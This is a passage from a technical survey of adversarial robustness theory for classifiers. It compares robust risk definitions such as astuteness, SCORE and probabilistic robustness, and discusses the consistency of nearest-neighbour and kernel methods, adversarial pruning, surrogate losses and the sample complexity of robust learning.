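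### Errors against the correct label at the altered input

Astuteness compares the prediction at an altered input with the label of the original input. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, prefer to compare it with the correct label of the altered input itself. If c(x) is the correct label at x, their error-region risk is

P[ h(x′) ≠ c(x′) for some x′ in B(x, r) ].

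*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) studies the same quantity and calls it the exact-in-the-ball risk. The classifier that matches c everywhere has zero risk at any radius. For example, if an adversary changes a 3 into a clear 5, this classifier predicts 5, which is then correct.

A classifier that always predicts the correct label can still have an ordinary robust risk as high as 1. In an example from Gourdeau and colleagues, inputs are strings of bits, and the label depends on whether the number of 1s among certain chosen bits is odd or even. Changing any one of these bits changes the correct label, so an adversary who can change one bit makes the correct classifier fail on every example under the ordinary definition.

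*Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) considers an adversary that can reach every possible input. In this case, a constant classifier minimises the ordinary robust risk, while the correct classifier minimises the exact-in-the-ball risk.

Either risk can be larger. Suppose the correct label on the three-point line changes at 0.2 and r = 0.4. The classifier that switches at 0.5 has an ordinary robust risk of 0, but its exact-in-the-ball risk is 0.2 because the adversary can move A to 0.3, where the classifier wrongly predicts minus. The classifier that switches at 0.2 has an ordinary robust risk of 0.2 and an exact-in-the-ball risk of 0.

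An example based on the work of Diochnos and colleagues shows how large the difference can be. Inputs are random strings of bits, and the correct label is plus only if ten particular bits are all 1. A classifier predicts plus only if those ten bits and 90 others are all 1. It almost always predicts minus and is right 99.9% of the time. If the adversary can change 20 bits, the classifier's astuteness is still about 99.9%, because changing the prediction to plus takes about 50 changes for a typical string. But the adversary needs only about five changes on average, and almost never more than ten, to make the correct label plus while the prediction stays minus, so the exact-in-the-ball risk at r = 10 is practically 1.

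This definition requires labels for inputs that may never occur in the data. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out that such labels are usually unavailable, so researchers typically can't measure this risk. In one of Gourdeau and colleagues' examples, no amount of data can determine these labels. The correct label is either always the first bit of the input or always the second, and the two bits are equal throughout the data, so both rules fit every sample. If an adversary flips one of the bits, the rules disagree, and any prediction is wrong under one of them. A classifier's risks under the two rules therefore add up to at least 1.

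Researchers can replace the correct labels with the predictions of a Bayes optimal classifier or of a trained model that approximates one. Kim and colleagues note that the meaning of robustness then depends on the reference model.

Even with the correct labels available, an adversary can turn a small error rate into a large one. Diochnos and colleagues study inputs that are uniformly random strings of n bits. For any labelling rule and any classifier with a 1% error rate, an adversary can raise the error rate to 50% by changing about 1.17√n bits, and to 99% by changing about 2.34√n. For 10,000-bit inputs, these are about 117 and 234 bits.

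The proof gives a lower bound on the number of strings that lie within a given number of changes of a string the classifier gets wrong. Among error sets of equal size, this number is smallest for a set like "all strings with fewer than k ones". The number of ones in a random string has a standard deviation of √n/2, and the 1% of strings with the fewest ones begin about 2.33 standard deviations below the average. An average string therefore needs about 1.17√n changes to reach them, and any other error set of the same size is at least as easy to reach. The result does not carry over directly to images, which are far from uniformly random.

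### Errors against the label probabilities

*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* applies a similar idea to models that predict probabilities. Let p(x) be the true label probabilities at x and q(x) the model's. Training usually measures the difference between them with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the two are equal and positive otherwise. The usual robust error is the average over x of

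the maximum over x′ in B(x, r) of KL(p(x), q(x′)).

The paper's self-consistent robust error, or SCORE, replaces p(x) with p(x′):

the maximum over x′ in B(x, r) of KL(p(x′), q(x′)).

If the model's probabilities are correct everywhere, every term in SCORE is 0, the lowest possible value. The usual robust error is not 0 for this model if p varies within the ball, because it compares the correct probabilities at x′ with those at x.

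For example, suppose there are only two inputs, equally common and close enough for the adversary to swap. The label plus has probability 0.2 at one and 0.8 at the other. A model that predicts these probabilities has a usual robust error of 0.83, since the adversary always swaps the inputs. A model that predicts 0.5 at both has an error of 0.19, which is the lowest possible. Minimizing the usual robust error therefore produces a model that can't distinguish the inputs. SCORE, however, is 0 for the model with the true probabilities and 0.19 for the constant model.

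SCORE does not protect the model where the true label probabilities change quickly. In this example, the adversary can reverse the optimal model's prediction on every input. If the original label still applies after the change, as with a payment from a stolen card, the model is always wrong under attack, while always predicting plus, or always predicting minus, is right half the time. SCORE also needs label probabilities at altered inputs, and these are undefined outside the support of the data distribution.

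Minimising SCORE directly would require knowing how the true probabilities change around each input. The paper found that estimates of this were too noisy to be of much use, so it replaced the KL divergence with a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. Let C be the average, over x, of the largest distance between p(x) and p(x′) within the ball. The triangle inequality gives

|usual robust error − C| ≤ SCORE ≤ usual robust error + C,

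where both errors use the new distance. Reducing the usual error is therefore useful at first, because it lowers the upper limit on SCORE. But once the usual error falls below C, further reductions raise the lower limit. In the example with two inputs, let the distance be the absolute difference between the probabilities of plus. C is then 0.6. The true model has a usual error of 0.6 and a SCORE of 0, while the constant model has 0.3 for both.

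This pattern appeared in the paper's one-dimensional simulation, where C was about 0.12. SCORE fell for roughly the first 100 training steps, then rose as the usual error dropped below C. On real data C is unknown, so nobody can tell exactly when the usual error drops below it.

On images, the practical method minimises the usual robust error but with squared differences instead of the KL divergence. The paper reports that this improved existing methods and, with a million generated images, gave some of the best results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack. This is good evidence for using squared differences in training, but weaker evidence for SCORE as a definition of robustness, because AutoAttack measures ordinary robust accuracy.

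### Allowing confusion between similar classes

*Relaxing Local Robustness* (Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) argues that some changes in prediction matter less than others. Mistaking a leopard for a jaguar is more understandable than mistaking it for a car, and if a picture shows two objects, either label may be reasonable.

Their relaxed top-K robustness applies to networks that give each class a score. A network has this property at x if, for some k up to K, the set of the k highest-scoring classes stays the same throughout the ball, though the order within the set may change. The paper's formal definition is slightly weaker because k can differ from one altered input to another, so no single set has to stay the same. The paper's certificates establish the stronger property, in which k is fixed.

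Suppose the scores are 5 for leopard, 4.8 for jaguar and 1 for car, and an attack can change the difference between any two scores by at most 1. The attack could make jaguar overtake leopard, so the prediction is not robust in the ordinary sense. But both scores are at least 3.8 above car's, so the answer is guaranteed to be either leopard or jaguar. If no set of up to K classes passes this test, the network gives no answer.

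Affinity robustness allows only sets of classes that all belong to a group the user has approved. One example in the paper groups highways and pastures, which often appear together in satellite images. Another uses the 20 groups of five related classes in CIFAR-100.

The best classifier under either objective no longer needs wide margins between classes that it may group together, so the user loses protection against attacks that confuse those classes. With two classes and K = 2, every classifier meets the requirement at every input, because the set of top two labels never changes. Leino and Fredrikson report fewer refusals and higher certified accuracy with the relaxed objectives. Part of that improvement is automatic, because any network that is robust in the ordinary sense also satisfies relaxed top-K robustness.

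### Tolerating a few bad perturbations

*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) considers random perturbations, for example drawn uniformly from the ball of radius r. A classifier succeeds on an example if its prediction is correct for at least a fraction 1 − ρ of these perturbations, where the tolerance ρ is usually small, such as 1%.

At r = 0.7 on the three-point line, the classifier that switches at 0.5 is wrong on a seventh of the perturbations of A, a seventh of those of B, and none of those of C. With a tolerance of 15%, it therefore has a perfect score, although its astuteness is 0.5.

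Robey and colleagues find the best linear classifier for two normal distributions with means at distance m on either side of the origin and variance 1 in every direction. A linear classifier is wrong on the part of the ball that lies beyond its boundary. This part makes up at most a fraction ρ of the ball if the centre is at least some distance v from the boundary. Tolerating a fraction ρ of random perturbations is therefore equivalent to resisting every perturbation of size v, and the best threshold is

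q / 2(m − v), where q = ln((1 − π)/π) and π is the share of plus examples.

The best threshold is the r-optimal threshold at ρ = 0, where v = r, and the Bayes threshold at ρ = 1/2, where v = 0. The table gives v for a tolerance of 1%, and the best threshold when m = 2, r = 1 and 20% of examples are in the plus class. With these settings, the Bayes threshold is 0.35 and the r-optimal threshold is 0.69.

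| Number of dimensions | v | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98r | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.63r | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.23r | 0.39 |
| 3,072 | 0.04r | 0.35 |

When the number of dimensions d is large, nearly all random perturbations are almost parallel to the boundary, so v shrinks in proportion to r/√d. Robey and colleagues prove that the gap between the lowest probabilistic robust risk of a linear classifier and the Bayes error shrinks at the same rate, and they present this as overcoming the trade-off between robustness and accuracy. But the trade-off disappears because the requirement weakens as d grows. In 3,072 dimensions, a classifier that may fail on 1% of perturbations has to resist an adversary only up to about 4% of the stated radius.

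Their experiments on CIFAR-10 and MNIST show the same difference between random and deliberate perturbations. The method trains on the worst fraction ρ of randomly drawn perturbations, because the share of failures is hard to optimise directly. The radius, which is the largest change allowed to any pixel value, is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for MNIST. In the table, "99% of random changes" is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under at least 99% of random perturbations.

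| Dataset and training method | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | 99% of random changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 94.4% | 1.3% | 79.2% |
| CIFAR-10, against attacks | 84.4% | 47.1% | 82.3% |
| CIFAR-10, probabilistic | 93.8% | 0.7% | 88.6% |
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.4% | 0.01% | 96.7% |
| MNIST, against attacks | 99.2% | 94.5% | 98.3% |
| MNIST, probabilistic | 99.3% | 26.0% | 98.5% |

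On CIFAR-10, probabilistic training gives the highest accuracy under random changes and keeps nearly all the accuracy of ordinary training, but the network has almost no resistance to attack. Robey and colleagues say it beats every other method under random changes by more than six percentage points, but their results show a lead of 5.7 points over the closest one, a variant of training against attacks called DALE. On MNIST, compared with training against attacks, probabilistic training is only 0.2 points more accurate under random changes and 68 points less accurate under attack.

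The result also depends on the distribution of perturbations. If the goal is to classify as many randomly perturbed examples correctly as possible, without a tolerance, the best classifier is the Bayes optimal one for the perturbed data. At r = 0.7 on the three-point line, uniform perturbations of A and B overlap between 0.3 and 0.7. B is more common, so the best classifier predicts plus from 0.3 upwards and is right 94.3% of the time. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) uses the Bayes error of data perturbed this way, plus a further term, to set an upper bound on the accuracy of a classifier that must give the same prediction throughout a neighbourhood.

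The real distribution of perturbations is rarely known, so Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, consider a set of permitted distributions. For each example, they take the lowest probability of a correct prediction under any distribution in the set, then average over examples. They prove that this average is at least the astuteness and at most the score for any single distribution in the set. It equals astuteness if the set includes distributions that put all their probability on one perturbation, which may differ between inputs.

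The classifier that switches at 0.5 on the three-point line illustrates this at r = 0.7. Under uniform perturbations, it is right with probability 0.93. If the adversary must use the same distribution for every example, its best choice is to move everything left by 0.6, which makes the classifier wrong only on B and lowers the score to 0.7. If the distribution can depend on the input, the adversary moves A right and B left, and the score falls to 0.5, which equals the astuteness.

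The user must still decide which distributions are plausible, and a very broad set brings back the worst case that probabilistic robustness was meant to avoid. Wang and colleagues search for the worst distribution among mixtures of normal distributions, using a neural network to choose the mixture for each input. On three image datasets, this gave lower scores than commonly assumed distributions did. But the search covers only these mixtures and may miss the worst of them, so the score can still be too high, just as a weak attack overestimates astuteness.

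### Can scores under different objectives be compared?

The ranking of two classifiers on the three-point line depends on the objective. One switches from minus to plus at 0.5, and the other predicts plus everywhere. The radius is 2 for every objective that includes a radius.

| Objective | Switch at 0.5 | Plus everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Astuteness | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Adaptive robust loss (one minus the loss) | 1 | 0.8 |
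| Voronoi-restricted accuracy | 1 | 0.8 |
| Right on at least 90% of random perturbations | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Right on at least 60% of random perturbations | 1 | 0.8 |
| Right about every input in the ball, if correct labels change at 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Raising only the tolerance, from 10% to 40%, reverses the ranking, because the classifier that switches at 0.5 is wrong on 37.5% of the perturbations of both A and B. Two papers' scores may therefore differ only because the papers use different definitions.

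Some scores bound others when the classifier, data, metric and radius are the same. Astuteness is never higher than Voronoi-restricted accuracy, because the restricted adversary can reach fewer inputs. It is also never higher than probabilistic robust accuracy at any tolerance. A classifier with 80% astuteness therefore scores at least 80% on both, but a high score on either does not guarantee high astuteness.

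Adaptive robust loss has no such relation to astuteness at a fixed radius. A classifier that predicts plus only within 0.4 of B or C has astuteness 1 at r = 0.4, but succeeds on just 20% of examples under the adaptive loss. The classifier that switches at 0.5 does much better under the adaptive loss than on astuteness at r = 2.

Robey and colleagues measured the accuracy of both CIFAR-10 networks under random changes and under attack. The probabilistic network scored 88.6% under random changes, 6 points higher than the network trained against attacks. Under attack, the network trained against attacks scored 47.1%, 46 points higher than the probabilistic network. The 88.6% and 47.1% should not be compared with each other, because they come from different tests. Which network is better depends on whether the user expects random changes or deliberate attacks.

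## Can these classifiers be learned from data?

Constructing the r-optimal or the neighborhood preserving classifier requires knowing the data distribution, but a learner has only a sample from it. In ordinary classification, many simple methods are consistent, meaning their accuracy converges to that of the Bayes optimal classifier as the sample grows, whatever the distribution. But accuracy depends only on predictions where data occur. Robustness also depends on predictions nearby, so a consistent method can keep producing fragile classifiers however much data it receives.

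### Two kinds of convergence

In their 2020 paper, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri call a learning method r-consistent if, for every distribution and any small tolerances ε and γ, a large enough sample gives with high probability

astuteness of the learned classifier at r − γ ≥ highest possible astuteness at r, minus ε.

The tolerance ε also appears in ordinary consistency. The tolerance γ means that the learned classifier is tested against a slightly weaker adversary than the r-optimal one, because a finite sample can't always locate a boundary exactly. Suppose minus examples are spread evenly along a segment and plus examples along a parallel segment at distance 1, with both classes equally common. With open balls and r = 0.5, the classifier whose boundary lies exactly halfway between the segments has an astuteness of 1.

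The boundary of a nearest neighbour classifier trained on a sample goes above and below the halfway line, because the sampled points on the two segments aren't exactly opposite each other. Where the boundary is below the line, the minus example directly beneath it is not robust, and where it is above the line, the plus example directly above it is not robust. Astuteness at r = 0.5 is therefore at most 1/2 for any sample size, although at r = 0.49 it converges to 1 as the sample grows.

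For the neighborhood preserving classifier, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021) measure astuteness over shrunken versions of the regions V_x. An altered input belongs to the shrunken region of x if its distance to x is less than κ times its distance to the nearest support point where x's label is not the more probable one. A method is neighborhood consistent if, for every κ below 1, its astuteness over these regions converges to the Bayes accuracy. On the three-point line, with A (minus) at 0, B (plus) at 1 and C (plus) at 9, the regions are:

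| Point | κ = 0.5 | κ = 0.9 | Full region V_x |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 to 0.33 | −9 to 0.47 | below 0.5 |
| B | 0.67 to 2 | 0.53 to 10 | above 0.5 |
| C | 6 to 18 | 4.74 to 90 | above 4.5 |

The slack keeps each region finite and away from the boundary, so a learner doesn't have to correctly classify inputs arbitrarily far from the data.

No method can converge to both classifiers on every distribution, because at r = 2 on the three-point line they label A differently.

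### Classes that lie far apart

Both papers study methods that predict by a weighted vote of the training labels, with weights that depend on the inputs but not on the labels. The k-nearest-neighbour classifier gives equal weight to the k training examples closest to the input. A kernel classifier gives an example at distance t from the input a weight proportional to K(t/h), where K is usually a decreasing function and the bandwidth h sets the scale. A histogram classifier divides the input space into cells and predicts by a vote of the training examples in the same cell as the input.

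In 1977, Charles Stone proved that such a vote is consistent under three conditions. First, as the sample grows, the total weight on training examples beyond any fixed distance from a random input must tend to zero, which keeps the vote local. Second, the largest weight must tend to zero, so that the vote averages over many labels and their noise cancels. Third, the expected total weight on the training examples in any region must be at most a fixed multiple of the region's probability.

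On r-separated data, labels are deterministic, so there is no noise to average out and locality alone ensures consistency. For r-consistency, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri require locality throughout a ball around a random input x. For any distances a < b, let x′ be the input within a of x that puts the most total weight on training examples farther than b from x′. That weight must tend to zero on average.

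To see why this is enough, suppose an adversary moves a plus example x to a point x′ at most r − γ away. Every minus example is more than 2r from x, so it is more than r + γ from x′. The training examples within r + γ of x′ are therefore all plus examples, and if they have nearly all the weight at x′, the vote is right.

Nearest-neighbour classifiers meet the condition, even with k = 1, provided k/n tends to 0 as the sample size n grows. A ball of radius b − a around x has positive probability, so it eventually contains more than k training examples. These are all within b of any x′ that is within a of x, so the k training examples nearest to x′ are also within b of it.

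Histograms satisfy Stone's conditions but fail the stronger condition, as an example from Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri shows. Inputs range from 0 to 1. Examples labeled plus are distributed uniformly from 0 to 0.25, and those labeled minus are distributed uniformly from 0.5 to 1. The gap of 0.25 makes the data r-separated at r = 0.1. The histogram method starts with one cell for the whole interval and halves any cell that contains too many examples. The cell from 0.25 to 0.5 never contains any examples, so it keeps the default label, minus.

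With enough data, this classifier labels every example correctly. But an adversary with r = 0.1 can move any plus example above 0.15 into the empty cell, which the classifier labels minus by default. These are 40% of the plus examples, or 20% of all the data if the classes are equally common, so astuteness is 0.8. A default label of plus would instead make the minus examples below 0.6 vulnerable and give an astuteness of 0.9. The nearest neighbour classifier, which has no default label, switches from plus to minus near 0.375 and reaches an astuteness of 1.

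Stone's conditions don't rule out this problem because a random input never falls in the empty cell. More data can make it worse. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri trained both methods on two interlocking crescents, again with r = 0.1. As the sample grew, the nearest neighbour classifier's astuteness approached 1, while the histogram's approached 0.5. They suggest the histogram does worse because its cells shrink as data accumulate, which leaves empty cells ever closer to the plus examples.

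Kernel classifiers are r-consistent on r-separated data if h shrinks to zero and K decays fast enough that K(ct)/K(t) tends to zero for every c > 1. The Gaussian kernel meets this condition, but a kernel that decays like a power of the distance does not, because distant examples keep a fixed share of the vote as h shrinks. With K(t) = 1/(1 + t²) and a small h, an example's weight is almost proportional to one over its squared distance. On the three-point line, B is more common than A, so B's examples outvote A's from about 0.45 upwards instead of from 0.5. The classifier is therefore never robust at A when r = 0.49. Its astuteness stays at 0.8, although its accuracy is perfect and an astuteness of 1 is possible.

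Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri give a different example of a kernel meant to be consistent but not robust, but the example fails. Their kernel levels off at 96% of its peak, so distant examples count almost as much as identical ones. On their data, where 90% of examples are plus, it predicts plus everywhere, so it mislabels every minus example even without an attack.

### Pruning the training set

When classes overlap or nearly touch, a classifier that copies the labels of nearby training examples reproduces every conflict between those labels. Yang and colleagues' method, adversarial pruning, first deletes the fewest training examples needed so that no two remaining examples with different labels are within 2r of each other.

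For two classes, the matching algorithm finds these examples in around a million steps when there are 10,000 examples and about as many conflicts. Finding the conflicts by comparing all pairs takes longer because it requires about 50 million distance calculations. With three or more classes, the greedy method may delete more examples than necessary, but it still leaves the classes separated.

At r = 2 on the three-point line, every A example conflicts with every B example, so pruning must delete all of one group. In a large sample, A is the smaller group, so pruning deletes it. Only plus examples remain, and the trained classifier predicts plus everywhere, which is r-optimal. In a sample of 10, however, A examples outnumber B examples about a quarter of the time. Pruning then deletes B, and if the sample contains C, the nearest neighbour classifier switches its prediction at 4.5 and has an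 astuteness of 0.7 instead of 0.8. This happens about 7% of the time with 100 examples and almost never with 1,000.

Yang and colleagues expected pruned classifiers to approximate the r-optimal one but didn't prove that they converge to it. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2020) proved that pruning is r-consistent for every distribution when followed by either nearest neighbours, with k a vanishing fraction of n, or a fast-decaying kernel with a shrinking bandwidth.

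On a large sample, the share of examples on which the r-optimal classifier is robustly correct is close to its astuteness. No two of these examples conflict, so pruning keeps at least that many. A nearest neighbour classifier trained on the kept examples is robustly correct on all of them, because moving a kept example by at most r leaves it within r of its original position and more than r from every kept example with the other label.

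Extending this from the sample to new examples is harder. The proof covers almost all of the distribution with finitely many small balls, and the tolerance γ lets it treat the inputs in each ball alike. The theorem does not give the sample size needed, and the number of balls can grow exponentially with dimension.

After pruning, a single neighbour is enough even when labels are noisy. The nearest neighbour classifier would otherwise copy the wrong label from every mislabelled example, but pruning removes most of these examples because they usually conflict with many correctly labelled ones nearby.

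Yang and colleagues tested pruning on nine two-class datasets, with every feature scaled to run from 0 to 1. They attacked 100 correctly classified test inputs and measured the average distance to the nearest adversarial example they found, where distance is the largest change to any feature. Pruning at r = 0.3 increased this distance on every dataset for all four types of classifier. For the nearest neighbour classifier, it rose by a factor of 1.19 to 4.69. Training the same classifier on attacked examples reduced the distance on eight of the nine datasets.

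A weak attack can't explain the nearest neighbour results, because the attack used computed the exact distance to every Voronoi cell with a different label. But the distance ratio doesn't show how much pruning reduces accuracy, because it counts only inputs that each classifier labels correctly. A constant classifier would have an infinite score, since no perturbation can change its prediction.

### Getting a whole region right

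Neighborhood consistency requires no pruning and no radius, but k-nearest-neighbour classification must use more neighbours to achieve it. Ordinary consistency requires only that k grow without limit while becoming a vanishing fraction of n. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that for neighborhood consistency k must also grow faster than log n, and that the method is then neighborhood consistent for every distribution.

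In the earlier example, inputs are uniform from 0 to 1 and η(x) = x. With a million examples and k = 138, the vote near 0.4 wrongly favours plus about 1% of the time, which hardly affects accuracy. But between 0.35 and 0.45 there are about 700 separate groups of 138 neighbouring examples, and several almost certainly have a plus majority. Each of these creates a small interval where the classifier predicts plus, and an adversary can move many nearby inputs into it.

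Below 0.5, the chance of a wrong vote shrinks roughly like

(4x(1 − x))^(k/2).

If k is C ln n for a constant C, the chance of a wrong vote shrinks only as a fixed negative power of n, while the number of separate groups grows almost in proportion to n. For values close enough to 0.5, the number of groups grows faster than that chance shrinks, so islands appear in every sufficiently large sample. The following limits come from extending Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's argument. The Bayes accuracy is 0.75.

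| k | Where islands persist | Limit of astuteness over the shrunken regions |
|---|---|---|
| ln n | 0.035 to 0.965 | at most 0.07 |
| 10 ln n | 0.29 to 0.71 | at most 0.49 |
| 100 ln n | 0.43 to 0.57 | at most 0.67 |
| Faster than ln n | nowhere | 0.75 |

In the first three rows, accuracy still converges to 0.75, because the islands occupy a vanishing share of the inputs.

When k grows faster than log n, the chance of a wrong vote where the label probability is any fixed distance from 0.5 falls faster than every power of n. The number of different groups of neighbours that can vote together grows only like a power of n, even in many dimensions, so the islands disappear. One neighbour is enough if labels are deterministic and the classes lie apart, because there is no noise to create islands.

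A similar restriction applies to the bandwidth h of kernel classifiers. If h is small, the label of an input outside the support depends almost entirely on the few nearest examples, which may be mislabelled. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's condition therefore requires h to shrink slowly as the number of examples n grows. For the Gaussian kernel, the limit is 1/√(ln n), and h must shrink more slowly than this quantity, which falls only from 0.27 to 0.19 between a million examples and a trillion.

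Two kernels were tested on overlaid circles of different sizes with 20% of labels flipped. The astuteness of an exponential kernel approached the Bayes accuracy of 0.8 for κ = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, but more slowly for larger κ. A polynomial kernel, which decays too slowly to meet the conditions, was accurate but became less robust as κ increased. Each measurement used only three trials of 20 test points, so the results show the direction of the effect but not its exact size. Histograms fail here too, because the regions V_x extend into empty cells.

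Chowdhury and Urner prove a more limited result for their adaptive balls. For this result, they set each ball's radius to half the distance to the nearest example of another class. They show that a nearest neighbour classifier trained on random points from these balls still converges to perfect accuracy when labels are deterministic.

At the original training inputs, the nearest random point always has the right label. To see why, suppose the nearest example of another class is at distance D from a training input. The random points made from that input are less than D/2 from it, while every point made from an example of another class is more than D/2 from it.

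The theorem's guarantee for new inputs requires enough data to cover the input space. The required sample size in d dimensions contains the factor (3√d/r)^d, where r is the radius at which the margin mass equals the permitted error. At r = 0.1, this factor is 1,800 in two dimensions and more than 10¹⁹ in ten. The theorem also concerns only ordinary error, so it shows that the added points don't permanently reduce accuracy, but not that they make the classifier robust.

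### Losses that a network can minimise

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which can't minimise robust risk directly. A network computes a score f(x) and predicts plus when the score is positive. A tiny change to the score rarely changes a prediction, so the gradient of the risk is zero almost everywhere. Training therefore minimises a surrogate loss φ(y f(x)), where y is 1 for plus and −1 for minus, and φ decreases as the score becomes more strongly correct. A common choice is the hinge loss, φ(t) = max(0, 1 − t). Adversarial training uses the largest loss in the ball around x.

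Without an adversary, driving the average of a convex surrogate loss to its lowest possible value also drives the error rate to the Bayes error, as long as the surrogate slopes downwards at zero. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) explains why this guarantee fails under attack and when it can be recovered.

In Frank's counterexample, inputs are uniform on a ball of radius r and both labels are equally likely at every point. Constant classifiers have a robust risk of 1/2, the lowest possible. A score of 0.01 everywhere except at the centre of the ball, where it is −0.01, has a robust risk of 1, because the adversary can move every positive example to the centre and every negative example away from it. But the worst-case hinge loss on each example is only 1.01, and no score can achieve an average below 1. Shrinking the scores towards zero brings the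 average worst-case hinge loss arbitrarily close to its minimum, while the robust risk stays at 1.

The problem arises because a convex loss has no reason to take a side when the labels are evenly split. At a score of t, its average over the two labels is

½(φ(t) + φ(−t)) ≥ φ(0),

so a score of zero is always among the best. Scores just above and just below zero are then almost equally good for the surrogate, but an adversary can exploit every change of sign.

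A surrogate loss φ works for every distribution exactly when, for evenly split labels, some score has an average loss below φ(0). No convex loss meets this condition. The margin loss min(1, max(0, 1 − t)) does, because a score of 1 gives an average loss of 1/2, while a score of 0 gives 1. But this loss is flat for negative t, so perturbed inputs that the network already misclassifies contribute nothing to the gradient.

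Convex losses can still be consistent for robust risk on particular distributions. If the data have a density, a convex loss that is consistent without an adversary is also consistent for robust risk if and only if the r-optimal classifier is unique up to degeneracy. For two equally common classes with normal distributions of the same variance, the hinge loss is therefore consistent at radii below half the distance between the means, but not at larger radii. It also fails in Frank's earlier example, which has a range of optimal switching points.

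An equivalent condition is that some optimal attack leaves no probability on inputs where the two labels are equally likely. On the three-point line, the attack that moves all of A and B to 0.5 meets this condition. The label plus then has a probability of 0.6 at that point, so predicting plus there is more accurate than predicting minus.

Frank's new bounds relate how fast the robust risk and the surrogate risk converge to their minimums. For surrogates that are consistent on every distribution, the excess robust risk is at most a constant times the excess surrogate risk. Without an adversary, the constant for the margin loss is 2, so a surrogate risk within 0.01 of its minimum ensures an error within 0.02 of the Bayes error. A linear bound also holds for convex losses if, under an optimal attack, the probability of plus stays at least some fixed distance from 1/2. For other cases where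 a convex loss is consistent, Frank gives a bound that depends on the distribution. Whether any of these bounds is the best possible remains open.

The bounds apply once training has brought the surrogate risk close to the lowest value any function can achieve on the whole distribution. A network may fail to get that close because it is too small, gradient descent stops early, or it has too few training examples.

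### How many examples does robustness need?

The convergence theorems for voting methods don't give the required sample size. Sample-size guarantees that hold for every distribution require a narrower goal, doing nearly as well as the best classifier in a chosen class. The VC dimension d of a class measures its flexibility as the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible combination. For example, linear classifiers in 10,000 dimensions whose boundary passes through the origin have a VC dimension of 10,000.

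Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, prove that robustness does not change the order of magnitude of the sample size in the worst case. To come within ε of the lowest robust risk in the class with probability 1 − δ, a learner needs at most a constant times

(d + log(1/δ))/ε if some classifier in the class has zero robust risk, and (d + log(1/δ))/ε² otherwise.

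These rates are the same as for ordinary learning. They hold for any set of permitted perturbations, including balls of any radius, provided the learner knows the set. Robust learning can't have a better worst-case rate, because ordinary learning is the special case in which the adversary can't perturb the inputs. In 2019, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro had proved a bound that could grow exponentially with d. Montasser independently proved the new rate for zero robust risk slightly before Hanneke and Shaeiri.

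Their learner, binomial bagging, draws many subsets of the training data by keeping each example with probability 1/2. On each subset it finds the classifier with the lowest robust risk in the class, then takes a majority vote of these classifiers at every input. The proof for the case of zero robust risk works by counting the training examples that the vote would get wrong if the learner had left them out.

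Suppose there are q such examples, and for each one pick a perturbed input where the vote fails. At least half of the subsets that omit an example produce a classifier that is wrong at that example's chosen input. Subsets that include the example never produce such a classifier, because each classifier has zero robust risk on its own training data. A classifier that is wrong at many of the chosen inputs must therefore come from a subset that omits all the corresponding examples, and omitting that many is exponentially unlikely.

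Counting shows that at least 1/16 of all subsets give classifiers that are wrong on at least q/5 of the examples. A class of VC dimension d can produce at most (eq/d)^d different patterns of errors on q inputs when q is at least d, where e is about 2.718, so at least one pattern must be fairly common. Yet any pattern with q/5 errors comes from at most a fraction 2^(−q/5) of the subsets. Both can be true only if

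2^(q/5) ≤ 16 (eq/d)^d,

which fails once q reaches 60d. The average robust risk of the learned classifier is therefore at most about 60d/n. With d = 10 and 60,000 examples, this is 1%. The number of inputs in each ball doesn't matter, because the argument uses only one perturbed input per example.

"Best" in this theorem means best in the chosen class. Suppose the class contains only the two constant classifiers. On the three-point line with r = 0.4, the better one predicts plus everywhere and has a robust risk of 0.2, while the r-optimal classifier has a robust risk of 0. Enlarging the class brings its best classifier closer to the r-optimal one but raises d. For the class of all classifiers, d is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Adversarial pruning converges to the r-optimal value, but the convergence result doesn't give a sample size that holds for every distribution.

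Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, compare the learner with all randomised classifiers and obtain sample-size bounds by making assumptions about the adversary's cost of moving an input. They also show that the optimal classifiers and attacks computed from a sample converge to those for the distribution. Their proofs rely on this cost varying regularly with distance, but for an adversary with a fixed radius r, the cost is zero up to r and infinite beyond it. In one of their examples, three balls share a single point, and moving the centre of one by an arbitrarily small distance separates it from the other two. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's tolerance γ deals with the same kind of sudden change.

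The theorem of Hanneke and Shaeiri is compatible with earlier evidence that robustness needs more data. In the example with 10,000 normally distributed features, one training example was enough for accuracy, but robustness took about ten. Both numbers are far below the worst-case bound for that class, which is of the order of 10,000/ε examples for either goal. Hanneke and Shaeiri acknowledge that work from 2018 established that robustness needs more examples for specific distributions, and their theorem allows any such increase that stays within the worst-case bound.

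Adversarial training looks for a single classifier in the class with low robust risk on the training data. The 2019 paper showed that this strategy can fail even when a classifier with zero robust risk exists. In one class of VC dimension 1, with a suitable set of perturbations, every method that must choose a classifier from the class fails. Binomial bagging avoids the problem because its majority vote need not belong to the class. The poor generalization of adversarially trained networks therefore does not contradict the theorem, and Hanneke and Shaeiri ask whether voting among several such networks would improve it.

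Voting also takes more computation. The exact method trains a classifier on each of the 2ⁿ subsets. A random selection of subsets is enough, but the number needed can still be exponential in d. Montasser proves that, for some classes, no method that learns only by repeatedly finding the best classifier on a chosen set of examples can avoid this.

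## How close do trained classifiers come to the best possible?

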